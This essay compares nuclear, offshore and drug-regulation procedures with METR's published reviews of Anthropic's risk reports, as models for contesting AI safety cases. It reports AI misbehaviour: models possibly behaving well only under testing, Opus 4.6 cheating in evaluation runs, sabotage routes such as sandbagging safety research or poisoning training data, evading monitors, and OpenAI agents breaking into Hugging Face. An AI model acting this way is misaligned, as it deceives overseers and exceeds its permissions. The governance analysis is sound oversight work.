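Thomson Reuters' *Law at the speed of innovation* points to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent body that resolves disputes between the US labour secretary and employers accused of breaking workplace safety rules. Its judges cannot regulate or enforce, so they are more independent than the NRC's boards, which belong to the agency that issues the licence. But a case there starts when the government accuses an employer. A panel modelled on it would help Larkfield contest a penalty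 but give the hospital no obvious way to contest an approval.

Another proposal, published in Lawfare, would have AI companies build internal courts to interpret the rules their models follow, with each ruling adding to a body of precedent. Such a court might clarify what a model should refuse to do, but it would not decide whether the evidence justifies releasing the model, and it would still be part of the developer.

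### Applying the checklist

A hearing is a good way to provide notice, reasons and the right to be heard. It could also provide good access to evidence if the panel can order Larkfield to produce its logs. A hearing can handle secret information to some extent. The NRC has procedures that let potential parties see certain sensitive information, and an AI panel could hear evidence about working attacks in private and publish the rest.

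**Standing.** The NRC's 50-mile presumption works because a reactor has a fixed location. An attacker using Larkfield's model could strike any hospital in the world, so a rule requiring special exposure to the risk might exclude everyone, while a rule requiring only some exposure would admit billions of people. A panel could instead recognise organisations that represent groups at risk, such as hospital associations, and have a publicly funded advocate represent everyone else. It would also need to combine similar objections, or 200 hospitals could each submit the English-only complaint. The NRC's reluctance to admit useful participants who lack standing suggests that it would be unwise to leave admission entirely to the judges' discretion.

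Even a six-month hearing is slow for AI. Anthropic publishes a new risk report every three to six months, so a panel could finish reviewing one just as the next replaced it. Two features of nuclear licensing could help. First, a licensing board hears only the admitted contentions. With that limit, a dispute about one test should take weeks rather than a year. Second, the NRC can approve a reactor design once and treat the design issues as settled when another applicant uses it. A panel could similarly examine Larkfield's monitoring system once and apply the finding to later models. The finding should expire when capabilities pass a stated level, because a more capable model might help attackers evade the same monitoring.

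**Appeal.** An NRC board's decision normally takes effect immediately, even if appealed. To pause it during the appeal, the losing side has to show imminent, certain and great irreparable harm, or that it is virtually certain to win. This rule might be reasonable for a limited AI release that the developer can switch off. But it would make an appeal almost pointless if the developer were publishing the model's weights, because attackers would have copies before the appeal began.

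The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) membership list for 2023 names 16 licensing judges, seven of them full-time. That is enough for a small caseload: NRC's *Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Panel (ASLBP)* (2025) lists eight numbered decisions for that year, at least three of them about the Palisades plant in Michigan. Suppose 12 AI developers each made four major releases a year, opponents contested a quarter of them, and each of the resulting 12 hearings took three judges six weeks. A panel for these cases would need 216 weeks of judges' time a year, or about five full-time judges working 44 weeks each. If opponents contested every release, it would need about 20.

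Finding five neutral panelists is feasible, even if many leading AI researchers have financial or career ties to developers. Kantrowitz's idea of taking judges from other fields makes it easier. A medical statistician can see that 30 breakthroughs are a small sample, and a bank's security engineer knows that criminals open second accounts. The panel would have more trouble with misalignment, because someone who has never trained a frontier model may not know how a model could behave well in a test and badly afterwards. The panel could appoint its own technical adviser for those disputes and let both sides question the advice. The adviser might well have worked for a developer, but would not vote.

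## Staged review by a regulator, with reply and appeal

Regulators that receive safety cases usually raise objections while the company can still change its design or argument, and then make the decision themselves. A panel, by contrast, rules on a dispute after the two sides have taken their positions. Reactor designers in Britain, offshore operators in Britain and Australia, and drug companies in the United States go through some version of staged review by a regulator.

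### The Generic Design Assessment

The Generic Design Assessment (GDA) is ONR's review of a reactor design, usually before anyone applies to build it on a particular site. The Environment Agency assesses the environmental side. ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024) divides the work into three steps. In the first, ONR and the developer spend about a year agreeing on what the review will cover. ONR then spends about a year looking for fundamental problems and about two more examining the evidence in detail. The developer pays ONR's costs.

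ONR reviews the main claims broadly and samples the rest, mostly where a weakness would be most serious. Its objections have three levels, shown here with examples from the Larkfield dispute.

| Level | When ONR uses it | Possible example for Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory query | It needs clarification or more information | Which languages did the testers use? |
| Regulatory observation | It sees a potential shortfall that needs new work | An English-only test may not support a claim about all users |
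| Regulatory issue | It sees a serious shortfall that could prevent approval | Monitoring missed 12 of 24 successful attacks in Portuguese |

If the developer answers a query badly, ONR can escalate it to an observation or an issue. For either one, the developer has to submit a resolution plan, which sets out the work it will do and how long this should take. ONR publishes the observations, issues and plans, and later its assessment, with commercial and security details removed. It does not commit to publishing queries.

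Members of the public submit comments through a website that the developer runs. The developer must respond to relevant points, and the regulators consider both the comments and the responses. One developer reports in UK HPR1000's *The GDA process* that it passed every comment and response to the regulators. The public therefore gets answers from the people who know the design best, but cannot make ONR raise an observation.

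A developer that disagrees with ONR can complain to the official who made the decision, then to that official's managers, and finally to the Chief Nuclear Inspector. It can then request a formal review, but ONR conducts the review itself and considers only the process behind the decision.

ONR's *New Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), an earlier edition of the guidance, describes how an assessment can end. If ONR is satisfied, it issues a design acceptance confirmation, which lasts ten years. If it is largely satisfied but significant problems remain, it can issue an interim confirmation, and the developer must solve those problems before safety-related construction can start. It can also refuse to issue either. Some remaining questions depend on the site or the operator, so ONR passes them to the future operator as "assessment findings". Neither confirmation is legally binding, and the operator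 still needs a site licence and specific permission to start building.

### Hitachi-GE's radiation figures

In 2014 the regulators were assessing the UK ABWR, a boiling water reactor designed by Hitachi-GE. They wanted to know how much radioactivity the plant's water, steam and pipes would contain in normal operation. Engineers need these figures, known as source terms, to design shielding and estimate workers' doses. According to ONR's *Assessment of the responses to RI-ABWR-0001* (2016), Hitachi-GE was relying on a summary of industry experience up to 1973, which took no account of the new reactor's materials or water chemistry.

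| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 April 2014 | The regulators raise an observation |
| January 2015 | Hitachi-GE replies with two reports |
| 6 March 2015 | After meetings with the company, ONR sends its criticisms in a letter |
| 2 June 2015 | The regulators escalate part of the observation to an issue |
| 25 November 2016 | ONR's assessment recommends closing the issue |
| 3 April 2017 | ONR closes the original observation |
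| December 2017 | The design receives its confirmation |

The two reports relied almost entirely on theoretical calculations. ONR's *Definition and Justification for the Radioactive Source Terms in UK ABWR* (2015), the notice that escalated the dispute, gave seven reasons for rejecting the reports. For example, Hitachi-GE had not justified assumptions that seemed to affect the results strongly, and it had no supporting evidence for its figures on contamination stuck to surfaces. The regulators mostly raised undercutting objections. They argued that nobody could rely on the company's figures, without claiming to know that the true levels were higher.

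In its *Resolution Plan for RI-ABWR-0001*, Hitachi-GE conceded that its approach had not met British expectations, but maintained that the reactor was safe. The dispute was about the adequacy of the safety case, which could fall short even if the reactor was safe. The company hired British consultants, moved staff to the UK, and obtained measurements from working reactors.

It planned to close the issue by 30 June 2016 but took almost five months longer. ONR sent it 38 queries containing 116 separate questions, and the two sides spent about 17 days in their main technical meetings. ONR compared some of the new figures with an independent estimate it had commissioned. ONR's inspector concluded that the remaining uncertainties would not change the figures much, and listed residual matters for other inspectors to follow up.

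ONR (2017) confirmed in *Closure of Regulatory Observation* that Hitachi-GE had submitted everything it promised under the original observation. This procedure is useful because a critic can compare the objection, the promised work and the final assessment to see whether ONR quietly dropped anything.

Few objections reach this stage. ONR's *Summary of the Step 4 Assessment of the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022) covers a five-year assessment of a design proposed for Bradwell in Essex. ONR raised 1,681 queries and 56 observations, about 30 queries per observation. The developer made 95 design modifications, and ONR left 243 assessment findings for the future operator to address. More than 40 specialist inspectors worked on the final step, and ONR spent about £9.3 million on outside technical support over the whole assessment.

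### Offshore acceptance and appeal

The GDA is voluntary, whereas offshore operators need the authorities to accept their safety cases. The UK Government makes the Health and Safety Executive and the Secretary of State jointly responsible for that decision. According to Oil and Gas UK Environmental Legislation's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case*, operators also need acceptance for any revision that makes a material change, before the change takes effect.

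The UK's *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* let a company appeal to the Secretary of State if the authorities refuse its safety case. The refusal stays in force during the appeal, so delay does not help a company that wants to start production. The Secretary of State shares responsibility for the original decision, so the appeal looks less independent than one to a court or tribunal.

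Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, gives its decisions in writing. Under its *Assessment Policy* (2024), it also offers to meet the operator after a rejection to explain its conclusions and reasons. The operator gets a reasonable opportunity to revise and resubmit the safety case. If NOPSEMA intends to withdraw an acceptance, it must notify the operator and consider the response.

People with a right to challenge the decision in court can ask for a statement of reasons. NOPSEMA's *Statements of Reasons under the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977* (2020) lets the regulator withhold trade secrets and information that others supplied in confidence, but the regulator must explain in writing why it left anything out. NOPSEMA decides case by case whether to publish the statement. A court reviewing the decision considers whether it was lawful, not whether the platform is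 safe enough.

### Drug companies' appeals

When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a letter listing the deficiencies. The company can do more work and resubmit its application. If it thinks the FDA is wrong, it can ask a more senior official, through formal dispute resolution, to overrule the division that made the decision. If it loses, it can appeal to the next level up, as far as the director of the agency's drug centre, and can then ask the commissioner to review the matter. The FDA aims to answer each appeal within 30 days.

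The senior official considers the evidence that the division had. The division must see any new data from the sponsor first. This rule avoids the problem that the Japanese study caused in the aspartame dispute.

Appeals can work quickly. In August 2019 the FDA refused to approve golodirsen, Sarepta's drug for a form of muscular dystrophy, citing kidney damage in animals and infections linked to infusion ports. Sarepta appealed, the director of the Office of New Drugs ruled in its favour, and the FDA approved the drug that December.

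The FDA's annual performance reports cover how promptly it answers appeals, but not how often sponsors win them. A success rate would be hard to interpret anyway, because sponsors choose which refusals to appeal.

Only companies whose applications have failed can use these appeals. People who think the regulator was too lenient have no equivalent route, although American nuclear licensing boards let some outsiders challenge an application. An example with invented numbers shows how one-sided appeals can increase wrongful acceptances. Suppose a regulator reviews 100 AI models, of which 20 are unsafe. It wrongly refuses 8 safe models and wrongly accepts 4 unsafe ones. Every refused developer appeals, and the senior reviewer overturns 4 of the 8 wrongful refusals but also 2 of the 16 correct ones. Wrongful refusals fall from 8 to 4, while wrongful acceptances rise from 4 to 6.

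If accepting an unsafe model is 99 times as bad as refusing a safe one, as in the earlier calculation, these appeals do far more harm than good. A better reviewer would help, and so would letting a hospital association or a public advocate appeal against acceptances, since nobody else has a reason to look for those 4 mistakes.

### Private bargaining and paperwork

One criticism of staged review is that it becomes a private negotiation. ONR attended more than 900 technical meetings during the UK HPR1000 assessment. In the Hitachi-GE dispute, the regulators held a three-day workshop to explain what they expected and agree on the company's plan, gave feedback as the work went on, and then judged the result. An inspector who has helped shape an answer may find it hard to reject that answer. ONR recognises a version of this problem and wants designs to be mature enough to minimise the risk of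 ONR becoming part of the developer's design process.

The reply is that a regulator that only accepted or rejected safety cases would leave companies guessing, and that a written record limits how much the two sides can concede to each other. This is convincing for observations and issues, which ONR publishes, but less so for queries, because a serious concern could be dropped in a meeting before the public hears of it. ONR could fix much of this by publishing every query and answer with confidential information removed.

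Another criticism is that the process mostly produces paperwork. The Hitachi-GE dispute partly supports this, because the regulator required the company to write a better justification, not to change the reactor. But without reliable radiation figures, nobody could tell whether the shielding was thick enough.

Other assessments have led to changes in the design itself. ONR counts 82 proposed design changes during its review of another reactor, the UK EPR, though some came from experience on other EPR projects and might have happened anyway. Even so, ONR thought the paperwork problem serious enough to rewrite its safety case guidance in 2026.

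The British government is more worried about delay. World Nuclear News' *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations* reports that a government taskforce called for a "radical reset" of nuclear regulation and made 47 recommendations. In ONR's *Improving design assessment for new nuclear power stations*, the regulators set a two-year target for assessing a design, not counting the initial step.

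### Can AI regulators use the same procedure?

An AI regulator could copy much of this by grading its objections, publishing its reasons, letting the developer repair the safety case, and having someone more senior review disputed decisions. Larkfield could answer the query about languages in a day and retest its safeguards in a few weeks. The regulator would have a reason to delay the release only if the retest went badly or Larkfield refused to do it.

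**Speed.** The Hitachi-GE dispute took about 31 months from the observation to the recommendation to close the issue. Anthropic would publish five to ten risk reports in that time. Even a recent observation about the Rolls-Royce small reactor took more than 14 months, according to ONR's *Closure of Regulatory Observation RO-RRSMR-006* (2026). Some of that time is specific to nuclear power, since testing a model in Portuguese is much faster than collecting data from reactors around the world. But ONR finds that assessment is most efficient when the design is stable and the developer submits all its documents at the start, and neither is normal in AI.

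A regulator could require Larkfield to freeze the version it plans to release, except for urgent fixes, which Larkfield could make at once and explain afterwards. The regulator would also need a rule about which later changes reopen the safety case. NOPSEMA's *Safety case lifecycle management* (2022) lists several triggers for a revision, including changed circumstances, a request from the regulator and the passing of five years, which is far too long for AI. The Australian Government (2024) has since clarified that removing a control measure identified in the safety case can also be a trigger. For Larkfield, removing identity checks or a large gain in the model's hacking ability would reopen the case, but a cosmetic change to its website would not.

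A regulator can find serious faults without knowing as much as the developer. For example, a reviewer doesn't need to be able to design a reactor to see that data from 1973 are a poor basis for a new one. Putting the burden of proof on the developer also helps.

Expertise still matters a great deal when the regulator can check only a sample. Suppose Larkfield's safety case contains 200 arguments, four of them seriously flawed, and the regulator can examine 40. If it chooses at random, it has about a 41 percent chance of missing all four. If it knows enough to narrow the search to 80 arguments that include all four, and chooses its 40 at random from those, the chance falls to about 6 percent. A regulator with only a handful of AI specialists would be much closer to choosing at random than ONR is, and Larkfield's staff would know which arguments the regulator had skipped.

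**Attackers.** ONR handles nuclear security differently from safety. Because an intelligent adversary acts deliberately, ONR does not use numerical risk estimates or the ALARP framework to make security decisions. Instead, the government determines the threat that a plant must protect against. An AI regulator could similarly specify an attacker with ten accounts, a month to work and fluent Portuguese. Larkfield and the hospital would then no longer have to argue about whether the relevant failure rate is 0.15 or 65 percent. Someone would have to update the description as attackers improved, and the public should be able to object if the attacker it described was too weak.

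**Control over release.** ONR can set legally binding "hold points", stages that an operator cannot pass without permission, such as the start of safety-related construction. Larkfield might need permission to expand access from 50 vetted firms to 500, to open it to the general public, and to publish the weights. However, a finished AI model, unlike an unbuilt reactor, can be dangerous before its release, because it could be stolen or misused by staff. The first hold point might therefore have to come before training.

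The hardest objections to handle this way are those that nobody knows how to resolve. Hitachi-GE and its regulators could agree that measurements from working reactors would improve the safety case. But if an AI regulator objects that a model might behave well only during testing, Larkfield may not know what evidence would be enough, and the regulator may not either. A resolution plan would then be little more than a research proposal. The regulator would have to keep the model at its current hold point or openly accept the doubt, and a senior official reviewing the same evidence would face the same choice.

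## Published reviews by independent evaluators

No regulator reviews frontier AI models the way ONR reviews reactors. The closest thing so far to a contested AI safety case is a set of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by METR, an evaluation nonprofit. METR published the first in October 2025 and two more in March and May 2026. In all three, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low or very low but listed faults in the argument. In the May review, it also found that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to support the conclusion.

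### How METR reviews a risk report

The October 2025 review was a trial run for both sides. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the models Anthropic had deployed by that summer posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes of its own accord and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report was practice for duties that the company's policy might later impose.

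METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR conducted its review. Anthropic gave a small METR team the full report, the redacted version it planned to publish, and a draft of its own internal review. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it wanted to rely on and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. One assumption was that nobody knew of a reason why the model's written reasoning would look misleadingly innocent.

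In one of its answers, Anthropic initially said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read for signs of bad intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Someone with only the published version would have had little chance of discovering this.

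METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the checklist answers, to compare those answers with what the employees believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That person's account was broadly consistent with the company's answers, which is reassuring but weak evidence.

METR lists each disagreement separately, usually next to the claim it concerns, so the entries work much like defeaters. It notes whether the problem is in the reasoning or in the information provided, and grades its severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the main conclusion. A critical issue is severe enough that METR would probably reject the main conclusion. None of the three reviews contains a critical issue.

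Anthropic sees drafts of the review and can reply, supply more evidence or change its report. In 2025 an earlier draft listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published review listed 9 and 3. Readers learned the totals but could not see most of the objections that had been dropped. Since March 2026 METR has published separate reviews of the original and revised reports, with a list of the issues removed. It sensibly recommends that people read the review of the original. If Larkfield added a line admitting that its testers wrote only in English, the later review would no longer include the objection that it had hidden this, but a hospital deciding how far to trust Larkfield would still want to know about the objection.

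### Four tests for redactions

Anthropic asked METR to say publicly whether its redactions to the pilot report were appropriate, as long as METR did not reveal what they covered. METR judged the redactions using four tests, which it applied again in its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*.

| Test | Question | Finding in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of material did the developer remove, and how much? | Five passages, all marked in the public version |
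| Justification | Are the stated reasons true? | Mostly; one passage labelled intellectual property was only commercially sensitive, and another needed a fuller label |
| Balance | Do the developer's interests outweigh the public's interest in knowing? | Yes, though Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
| Materiality | Does the missing material affect the reviewer's disagreements? | It had little influence on METR's conclusions |

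The tests give readers independent assurance that the redacted text is what the developer says it is. Materiality is probably the most useful test, because readers can accept a redaction that has no bearing on the argument.

But the four tests apply only to passages that a developer has written and then removed. The risk report that METR reviewed in May had no redactions to assess. The report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic never included in it, including the full staff survey and internal monitoring results, and METR did not examine whether these omissions were appropriate. Larkfield could pass all four tests by leaving its worst transcripts out of the safety case from the start.

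### The March 2026 review

METR's March review covered Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent METR the draft on February 11, received a draft review on February 25, and had revised its report by March 3. In the report, Anthropic made four general claims and then argued that each of eight routes to harm contributed little risk.

| Anthropic's claim | METR on the reasoning | METR on the claim |
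|---|---|---|
| Current training is relatively unlikely to give a model dangerous, coherent goals of its own | Sufficient | Agrees |
| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Agrees |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Limits on the model's hidden reasoning and planning make ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's safeguards | Significant issues | Agrees |

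METR's uncertainty about hidden goals weakens the assessment's clean result. METR expected the model to recognise that many of the test scenarios were artificial, in which case it might behave well only during tests. Anthropic had argued that it generated new scenarios for each run, which would stop a model from memorising them but would not make them look real.

METR also listed misbehaviour it already knew about. For instance, while measuring how long a task the models could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and 5 in which its predecessor did, though it had not checked the two in the same way. It thought similar behaviour might have gone undetected. These doubts also applied to three of the eight routes, because Anthropic's arguments about them relied on the same assessment. The three routes were subtle underperformance on safety research, poisoning of future models'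 training data, and sabotage of decisions inside major governments. METR "mostly" agreed that each added little risk.

Anthropic's 2025 report had stated that its conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards. One of METR's objections was that the new report omitted this condition, which METR wanted restored.

Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions privately, and some of the answers disposed of METR's objections:

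- METR had said that Anthropic needed to investigate why Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research less often than earlier models. Anthropic explained part of the cause, and METR dropped the issue.
- METR had suggested checking whether the model mentions its cheating in its written reasoning. Anthropic replied that on the test in question it generally does, and METR dropped this issue too.
- METR had asked for the model's score on a test of rare, deliberate failures, which Anthropic had called unreliable without giving the result. Anthropic confirmed that the score was low, and later added information to the report.

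Another reply from Anthropic led METR only to downgrade an objection from significant to minor. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4 percent of them, but that staff had done a basic check of those by hand.

In a further reply, Anthropic disclosed that its experiment on whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected mistakes.

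Private replies are efficient, and a developer will say things confidentially that it would never publish. But the public then learns that an objection is closed without learning why. It would be better for the report to include, by default, any answer that closes an objection, unless the answer contains a real secret. This eventually happened with the test of rare failures.

Anthropic's revisions removed two more significant issues and six minor ones. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

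### The May 2026 review

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* dealt with the danger that a model might automate research and development well enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Opus 4.6 and less capable models. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research because it could not replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and that it could not automate other dangerous fields either because AI research was an early proxy for them.

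Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the first step rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not said "unlikely" and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

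METR's most serious complaint about the questionnaire was that its most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 30 percent, they would all have ticked "unlikely", and Anthropic could have published the same sentence. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1 percent" or letting people write a number.

The follow-up was also lopsided because Anthropic checked only the alarming answers. People can misread a question in either direction, so this would correct mistakes that overstate the danger and leave those that understate it. Employees might also feel more pressure in a direct message than on a form. METR graded this as minor because it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, although it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

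One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but had counted the missing answer as a no. The accurate result was 15 people below 50 percent and one unknown. METR had missed this in its March review, which said that all five had changed their answers to no. It found the error only by asking about the survey again, which is a good reason to let one reviewer follow a developer over several reports.

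The survey's framing also encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic named ASL-4, the higher safety level it was deciding whether to rule out, in the survey's title, and told staff in the first line that their answers would be a main input to that decision. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR also doubted, based on its earlier research, that people can accurately judge how AI affects their own work.

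Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the later steps of the argument. METR thought AI research probably is an early proxy for other fields, but Anthropic had given no argument for this. Ruling out full automation also does not rule out danger, because progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction.

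METR still agreed with the conclusion. Anthropic's private answers had helped somewhat, but METR relied substantially on its own tests of the model and on months of public use with no credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field. In its announcement, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the original report to rely on.

This is the clearest example so far of how a safety case can be inadequate even if its conclusion is true. Much of the evidence that persuaded METR existed only because Anthropic had already released the model, so that evidence could not have justified the release. Nobody should plan to collect missing evidence by releasing a model that could do irreversible harm in its first week.

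METR's grades don't show this result because they measure whether a flaw changes METR's view of the risk. Outside evidence can therefore keep a flaw from being graded "critical" even when the developer's own argument fails. METR graded no issues as critical, but acknowledged that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information and might have graded some that way. A separate grade for whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion would keep readers from mistaking the absence of critical grades for a sound argument.

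| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 6 | Anthropic shares unpublished evidence and the review begins |
| March 25 | METR sends a list of its disagreements |
| April 14 | METR sends a draft review |
| April 27 | METR sends two finished versions, one of the original report and one that assumes certain corrections |
| May 8 | METR publishes both |

METR expected Anthropic to make only small corrections, disclosing the missing answer and adding the word "modest" where it described the improved tools. These corrections removed one significant and one minor issue, but METR still found the evidence inadequate in the version of its review that assumed them. The process took nine weeks, which is quick by the standards of nuclear regulation, but by then Anthropic had another model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the risk report nor the review covered.

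### The veto

METR's confidentiality agreement with Anthropic let the company remove sensitive information from METR's reviews. During the pilot phase, Anthropic could also veto publication of the March and May reviews, but it did not. In March, METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. The May review had no redactions.

A veto over publication is less powerful if the public knows that a review is under way, and Anthropic let METR disclose this throughout. Suppose that 10 of every 100 risk reports are inadequate, and that a reviewer criticises 8 of those 10 and none of the others. The developer vetoes all 8 critical reviews, and 5 percent of the 92 favourable ones go unpublished for innocent reasons. Of the roughly 12.6 unpublished reviews, 8, or 63 percent, are critical. A public that knew about the reviews would treat silence as a bad sign.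 If the developer could also keep a review's existence secret, the public would not know that it was missing.

The veto could still do harm before it is used, by encouraging a reviewer to soften a draft to avoid it. The May review does not read as if it was softened. But it criticised the evidence for a conclusion that METR agreed with, and neither side has yet had to deal with a review that finds a profitable model dangerous.

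### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff now had "employee-like access". The terms had been disputed until shortly before. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, as its later article *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* notes.

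Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can no longer veto what the team publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

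Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The access is similar, but bank examiners report to an authority that can order the bank to change, while METR reports to the public. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that Anthropic calls the comparison imperfect. It also reports that METR researchers outside the embedded team, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects, cannot see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, since METR works with its competitors, but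 it means that fewer colleagues can check the team's reasoning.

### Reviews of the August 2026 risk report

Outside reviewers examined individual sections of the August 2026 risk report, but not under the new terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report, and called their review relatively lightweight. METR published it on October 20, five days after the announcement, but Anthropic had engaged the reviewers earlier and still held a veto. Anthropic made no redactions. SecureBio was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in mid-October.

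METR examined the section on automated research much more closely. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates" how much Anthropic's progress was accelerating, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

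The same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported a broader study based on staff interviews and about 11 weeks of internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI was responsible for much of the acceleration. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

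Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would give other companies a roadmap and worsen the risk METR was describing. This argument is reasonable for hiding techniques but less convincing for hiding the size of an effect or the researchers' certainty, and readers cannot tell how much of the missing evidence was of each kind. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

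The passages redacted from METR's March review hardly affected its conclusions. In November METR had much deeper access than in March, but the public could check far less of its review. Deep access may always make a review harder for the public to check, because the most informative evidence about a frontier model is often also the most valuable to a competitor. A second evaluator with the same access would help, since readers could at least see whether two teams independently reached the same conclusion.

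Anthropic could redact any non-public information from both November documents, a much broader right than the one it described in October. McCandlish also called the work separate from the embedded programme. These reports are therefore a poor guide to how the new terms will work.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September 2026, after the company's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that July. On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the limits. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

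| Assessor | Task | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
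| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish |

Apollo's assignment comes closest to a review of a safety case. Six people will spend four months testing four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The commentator thezvi quotes the publication terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will write two reports, and OpenAI may request redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

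A more troublesome rule bars Apollo from publishing what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If an engineer at Larkfield told an assessor that monitoring had been down for a week, the assessor could publish this only with the outage logs or Larkfield's formal confirmation. The rule has a good reason behind it, since employees can be mistaken. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse too often.

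Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale. She objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. She points out that employees tell reviewers what they are missing. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. The critics are right that this is less than Altman promised, but it is still more than most developers offer. thezvi makes the same criticism but also welcomes the choice of assessors.

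### Payment, selection and power

METR depends on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Taking no payment removes the most direct conflict of interest, but METR still depends on companies for access. Its list of past assessments notes that it assessed the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, without the companies' involvement. Nobody can study an unreleased Claude or GPT model that way, so an evaluator that offends a developer may lose the chance to review its next model.

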